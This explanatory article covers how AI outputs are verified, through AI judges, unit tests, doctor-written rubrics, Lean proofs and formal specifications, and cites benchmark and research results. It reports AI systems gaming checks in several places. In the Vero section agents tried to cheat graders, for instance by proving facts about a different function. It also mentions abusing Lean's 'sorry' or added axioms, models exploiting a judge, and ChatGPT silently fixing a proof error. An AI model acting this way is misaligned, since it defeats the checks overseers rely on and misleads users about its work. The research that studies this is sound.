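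Gorbett and Jana tested models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer causes more surprise than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU's multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, the score averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. The score was almost unrelated to how much more accurate the second model was. One of the best scores, 0.90, came when Qwen checked OLMo, a model from a different family with the same 7 billion parameters. They conclude that differences in training matter more here than a difference in strength.

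Qwen and OLMo were the same size, but Qwen answered 72 percent of the questions correctly and OLMo 56 percent. In every pair, the checker was at least as accurate as the model it checked, so the experiment can't show whether a weaker model from another family would help.

The results were different on trivia questions, which required recalling facts without a list of options. Checkers that were much more accurate than the first model scored 0.78 on average, while those with only a small advantage scored 0.59. When Qwen checked Mistral, which was almost equally accurate, the score was 0.42, worse than guessing. Models of similar strength may lack the same facts, which would leave the checker no basis for flagging the first model's mistake. These scores indirectly show that errors overlap more on some tasks than on others, but they don't give a value for ρ.

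How developers ask for the second opinion also matters. When the researchers asked the second model outright whether an answer was right, it did barely better than guessing on general knowledge. They also had it answer the question itself and compared the two answers. On general knowledge, this worked about as well as measuring surprise (0.76 against 0.75), and on school mathematics it worked far better (0.90 against 0.62). It takes more computation, because the second model has to write an answer.

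Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven judges in their debates. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but no method significantly improved the accuracy of groups of models. Shared errors would explain this, although the study didn't measure them separately. When similar models discussed a case, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a wrong minority corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in diverse panels.

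### Missing the same information

Two checkers can also make the same mistake because both lack the evidence needed to catch it. If neither judge model has the shop's pricing rules, both may approve a patch that breaks those rules, even if the models were trained very differently.

In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked an AI assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. An AI judge that saw only this reply approved it three times out of three. When the judge could also read the passages, it flagged the reply because one of them gave a price range.

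Researchers at the company Hosho compared three AI judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On one test of whether claims matched their source, where chance is 0.5, all three scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it. Access to the evidence mattered far more than the choice of judge. On one test, the judges kept 98 percent of their ability to find errors when given only the most relevant 11 percent of the source.

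Feedback from a judge that lacks the necessary information can make a model's work worse. In a test of following instructions, a model initially met 84 percent of the requirements, but only 70 percent after it revised its work in response to a judge that hadn't seen the task at all. A judge that saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements lowered the figure nearly as much. Asking the model to revise without giving it feedback raised the figure from 84 to 87 percent, and giving it an accurate list of its failures raised it to 90.

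One remedy is to let the judge search for evidence, run code or inspect files before it decides. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges that carry out such checks and found uneven gains. For the invoice patch, such a judge could look up the pricing rules and try an order with both a discount code and a gift card. But if the shop has never decided how the two should combine, the judge can't find the right total by searching.

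## Tasks that a program can check

Once the online shop decides how a gift card and a discount code should combine, a programmer can write the rule into a test, and a program can check every later patch against it at almost no cost. Developers now do much of their reinforcement learning on tasks of this kind, partly because a confident tone or a friendly explanation has no effect on a test. How much a pass is worth depends on the check:

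| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer match | The final answer equals the stored one | Whether the reasoning is sound and the stored answer is right |
| Unit tests | The program gave the expected results on the tested inputs | All other inputs, and whether anyone can maintain the code |
| Expert-written rubric | A judge model found that the answer meets the listed criteria | Anything the experts left out, and the judge's own mistakes |
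| Formal proof | The formal statement holds in every case it covers | Whether the statement is the one people meant |

The order reflects how much of an answer each check can cover, not how reliable its verdict is. A rubric can cover more of what a user wants than a test suite, but a judge model must decide whether the answer meets each criterion, and it may be wrong.

### Matching a stored answer

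If the task is to add the primes below 20, a script checks whether the answer is 77. A model that leaves out 2 and 7 but includes 9 also gets 77 because its mistakes cancel out, and training then rewards all three mistakes. Lucky passes are common on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model reliably answers 60 percent of the questions and picks at random from four options on the rest. On average, it gets 70 percent right, and one in seven of those correct answers is a guess.

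Checking only the final answer can reward faulty reasoning whose errors happen to cancel. Training on many attempts at the same problem limits this, because sound reasoning reaches the correct answer far more consistently. But developers still need a correct answer to compare against, so the method suits problems that somebody has already solved or that a program can solve.

### Code that passes its tests

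SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programmers, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. As Epoch AI explains, the model receives the project's code from before the fix and a description of the problem, then writes a patch. A program runs tests that failed before the human fix, to see whether the patch solves the problem, and tests that already passed, to see whether the patch breaks anything.

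METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, whether they would accept such patches. They worked on three of the projects and reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing who had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them.

METR used that figure to adjust for the maintainers' inconsistency. If they accepted 34 percent of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted rate would be 34/68, or 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average test score was 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rate.

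Some rejections were about style or the project's standards. In more serious cases, the patch broke other code or didn't solve the original problem. The tests missed these faults even though people had chosen the benchmark's problems with some care.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The models had only one attempt, while a human contributor normally revises a patch after a reviewer's comments. The reviewers also couldn't run the project's usual automated checks. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now well behind the frontier. The finding about the tests is more durable than the finding about the models, because a better model can still pass a test that covers too little.

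Tests can also reject good work. Maintainers reviewed a small sample of failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10 percent of the benchmark's tasks are wrong, ambiguous or impossible to solve. A model that scores above 95 percent is therefore probably passing some flawed tasks, perhaps by recalling the original fix or guessing what the tests expect. If developers train on tasks with similar flaws, they penalise some correct patches and reward such guessing.

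### Rubrics written by doctors

A unit test cannot determine whether a reply to a worried parent is good medical advice. HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) instead scores replies in 5,000 health conversations using criteria written by 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries. It has 48,562 different criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A judge model, GPT-4.1, checks whether a reply meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the most a reply could earn.

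Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever. A doctor might give 10 points for advising urgent care if the baby is under three months old, 5 points for asking the baby's age, and −10 for suggesting aspirin. A reply that meets the first two criteria and avoids the third scores 15 out of 15. It would still score 15 if it also recommended a dangerous dose of paracetamol, unless the doctor had included a criterion about doses.

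The researchers compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with doctors' verdicts on criteria that apply to many conversations. Its macro-F1 score was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It did better than the average doctor on five of the seven themes. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with doctors about as well as another doctor would, but this partly reflects how often doctors disagree.

That agreement is also only about whether a reply meets a criterion that somebody has already written. It doesn't measure how often the criteria miss something important, or how the judge would perform after a model has trained against it for a long time and may have learned to exploit it, as some of the Qwen Team's models did.

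### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof can cover every possible input. Suppose the shop's function computes total(*p*) = *p* − *p*/10, and a programmer wants to prove that total(*p*) = 9*p*/10 for every price *p*. The proof has two steps:

1. Replace total(*p*) with its definition, which gives *p* − *p*/10.
2. Apply a rule of arithmetic that someone has already proved, which gives 9*p*/10.

Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. If the code applied the discount twice, the first step would lead to 81*p*/100, and no valid step could turn that into 9*p*/10 for every price. A test of a €100 order would also catch this bug, but only the proof rules out a mistake at any other price.

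Lean's kernel can check a proof regardless of who wrote it or why they chose each step, so a person can accept a proof from a model they don't trust. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes formal mathematics as a reinforcement learning environment in which a model searches for valid steps towards a theorem and Lean checks them. Because Lean doesn't need a stored answer, developers can train models on problems nobody has solved.

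A model could abuse a few of Lean's features. It could write "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof, or add the desired conclusion as a new axiom. One standard precaution is to have Lean list every axiom that a theorem relies on. *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026) reports that this check found only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic.

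The kernel itself can contain mistakes. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a bug in the summer of 2026 briefly let it accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Other checkers can catch such bugs.

A mistake in the statement is harder to guard against. Suppose a programmer proves that the total is correct for every order that is free and costs more than €10. No such order exists, so the theorem is true whatever the code does. To catch problems like this, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) used one model to translate each Lean statement back into literal English and another to compare the result with the original, looking for missing conditions, altered conclusions and assumptions that nothing could satisfy. This is useful, but it makes part of the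 check depend on AI judges again.

### What people still had to judge in 2026

Some theorems have statements that are easy to read. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's Claude wrote a complete 13-million-line Lean proof in 11 days, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. A reader can tell what the proof establishes from the statement, without reading those lines. A program also confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics.

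The proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes more effort to read. Groups describe symmetry, and every finite group is built from simple ones, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, including 26 that belong to no larger family. More than 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which Scientific American puts at up to 15,000 pages across hundreds of journal articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the company Axiom Math, describes how dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff took 24 days to produce a version that Lean accepts. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

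Few people could have checked those 15,000 pages, and Lean made it unnecessary. People still have to confirm that the formal definitions describe the right groups. If the definition of one family accidentally included every simple group, the theorem would be trivially true. Checking the definitions takes expertise, but far less work than checking the proof.

NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic published a 70-page paper on its proof of VP ≠ VNP, along with the Lean files, and acknowledged that no human mathematician had checked the proof. This matters less than it would for an ordinary paper, because the Lean kernel and other programs had checked the steps. Here too, people still have to confirm that the formal definitions of a circuit, the permanent and polynomial growth match those in the original conjecture. The three independent checkers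 that accepted the proof can't confirm this, because they all started from the same formal statement.

A Lean proof also doesn't verify the written proof that accompanies it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) began by giving ChatGPT a faulty school-level proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asking for a Lean version. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). ChatGPT corrected the error without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof. Anyone who took the valid Lean proof as support for the original argument would have been misled.

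Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. To bound one function, the written proof uses four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof takes a different route. In another place, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch does not cast doubt on the theorem, but mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof have to check it themselves.

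Bastounis and colleagues also show that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, since the general problem is harder than predicting whether an arbitrary program will stop. That result is about the worst case, but people can still carefully compare one theorem with its formal version.

OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof left the most for people to judge. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces. To solve a Millennium Prize problem, mathematicians must show that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI finished its written proof of existence on 9 September 2026 and the Lean version on 16 October, according to a company statement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). The outside physicists David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov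 then examined the proof.

The committee's main task was to check that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee said it was satisfied on 10 November, although it did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the committee also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof, an objection that no proof checker could have raised.

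The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit objects to what was proved rather than to the steps of the proof. Mathematicians can construct such a theory as the limit of simpler approximations. A weak existence argument shows that some sequence of approximations has a limit, but not that the limit is unique or has the expected properties. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), Woit points out that the prize's official description, which Jaffe co-wrote, excludes weak existence unless other techniques establish such properties. He argues that OpenAI proved only this excluded version. The committee nevertheless judged that the proof had solved the existence half of the problem. Checking the code further can't settle this disagreement, which is about what the problem requires.

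### Software with a proof attached

A proof about software raises the same difficulty. It relies on a specification, which is a formal list of what a program must do, and companies need far more specifications than mathematicians need famous theorems. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,006 competitive-programming problems, each with a specification, a program and a machine-checked proof. Experts had reviewed every specification, but when the researchers deliberately generated wrong outputs and tested whether each specification would reject them, they found that 60 specifications were incomplete.

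In one problem, a program must find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 for both if the number is missing. The original specification did not require each position to be −1 or at least 0, so it allowed answers such as −9 and −8. A program that returned them could have had a valid proof. Ordinary tests exposed the gap, so they are worth running even on software that has a proof.

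GPT-5.5, the strongest model that Xie and colleagues tested, wrote working code for 97.5 percent of the problems, an adequate specification for 57.2 percent, and a valid proof for 13.8 percent. When it had to produce all three from the plain-language description, it succeeded on 6.8 percent.

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) moved from single problems to whole projects in *Vero*, adapting 43 existing software projects to Lean and supplying 2,705 specifications. One specification, for a bank, requires a newly created account to have a balance of zero. A program could meet this requirement and still empty every other account, so the bank needs further specifications to rule that out.

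In one version of the task, AI agents wrote both the code and the proofs. In the other, they received working code and wrote only the proofs. A project counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification within 90 minutes.

| Model | Projects solved, code and proofs | Projects solved, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
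| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

At its highest setting, GPT-5.5 proved 87 percent of the individual specifications when it also wrote the code, but completed only 63 percent of the projects. The remaining specifications often depended on the same few missing facts about the whole program. The Claude models were limited partly by time, since they were still writing proofs at the deadline. Newer models would probably do better, but there were ten projects that no model completed in either version.

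Because the agents were free to write the code, they could sometimes make the proofs easier. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler but less efficient one that met the same specifications. The specifications didn't require speed, so a program could be proved correct and still be too slow for a company that needed fast software.

Agents also tried to cheat. The grader rejected as cheating 14 percent of the attempts on specifications that GPT-5.5 left unproved at its highest setting. Ye and colleagues copied only the permitted parts of an agent's work into a clean project and rejected any untrusted axioms. They also used a judge model to look for tricks, such as proving something about one function while the computer runs another. So even a formal check can depend partly on an AI judge when the model being tested controls some of the surrounding code.

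Some specifications also contained errors. Agents could submit a proof that no program could meet a specification or that several specifications contradicted each other. During the benchmark's construction, these proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. They can't reveal an error in a specification that a program can meet, so people reviewed every specification.

### A proof with every answer

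Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum take the idea further in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). They train a model to give an answer and then convince a fixed program, the verifier, that the answer is right. The verifier may ask several questions before it decides. Its essential property is soundness:

for every input, every wrong answer and every model, P(verifier accepts) ≤ s

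Here *s* is a small number that the verifier's designers can calculate. If one round of questions has *s* = 1/2, 20 independent rounds reduce it to less than one in a million.

One of their tasks is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the model can prove it by stating that 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. The verifier confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model answers 12, the verifier finds that 12 doesn't divide 30. If it answers 3, it needs multiples of 84 and 30 that add up to 3, but every such total is a multiple of 6. For this task, *s* is zero.

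A model counts as self-proving if it also succeeds often enough on ordinary requests:

P(answer is right and verifier accepts it) ≥ β

This second condition is an average over some mix of requests, like an accuracy score. Soundness applies to each request separately, so a wrong answer about even a rare kind of invoice passes the check with probability at most *s*.

Soundness also avoids two problems that weaken claims based on sampling. If people start sending harder requests, or developers fine-tune the model again, β may fall but *s* stays the same, so users would see more refusals rather than more wrong answers. And because soundness holds for every possible model, training cannot teach a model to fool the verifier more often than *s* allows. The trained verifiers in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments had no such guarantee, and some remained vulnerable to new attackers.

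Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In the first, the model imitates records of conversations that convinced the verifier. In the second, the model makes its own attempts to convince the verifier and learns from those that succeed. Like other training on pass/fail rewards, the second method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

The approach requires an exact definition of a right answer for every input, a sound verifier that is practical to run, and proofs that the model can find. Greatest common divisors and many theorems meet all three requirements. Software meets them only once someone has written a good specification, and *Vero* shows how often a model may still fail to find the proof. A request to explain opportunity cost fails the first requirement, so a verifier would have no exact standard to check an answer against.

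### Whether the gains carry over

Developers can run millions of attempts when a program checks the results, but perhaps only thousands when an expert does. Models might therefore improve fastest on tasks that a program can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

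METR's patches offer a small test of this, because both a program and a maintainer checked each one. Test scores rose about 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, which fits a growing gap, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

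Acceptance rates also improved, and the main advance from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. Some of this improvement may have carried over from training on tests, but Anthropic also trains on human preferences, so the study can't separate the causes.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested transfer more directly in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They examined more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had gained little elsewhere. They then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning generally did well in other areas too, while those trained to imitate written solutions often lost general abilities. The reinforcement learning result is encouraging for training with verifiable rewards, though many of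 the other tasks, such as coding and science questions, also had answers that a program could check.

*VeriContest* suggests that ease of checking alone doesn't explain which tasks models do well. A program can check a proof completely, yet GPT-5.5 did far worse at writing proofs than at writing specifications, which are harder to judge. Developers had probably trained it much more on ordinary programming than on proving programs correct. Part of the gap may therefore come from developers' choice of training tasks, which they can change.

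Other differences will be harder to remove. The physicist Vishnu Jejjala, quoted in HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, credits the Yang–Mills result to a fixed target, an existing strategy and a computer that could check every line. Physicists haven't agreed on what statement a model should prove in quantum gravity. Practice on theorems may make a model better at reasoning about quantum gravity, but a proof checker can't reward it for choosing the right physical principles.
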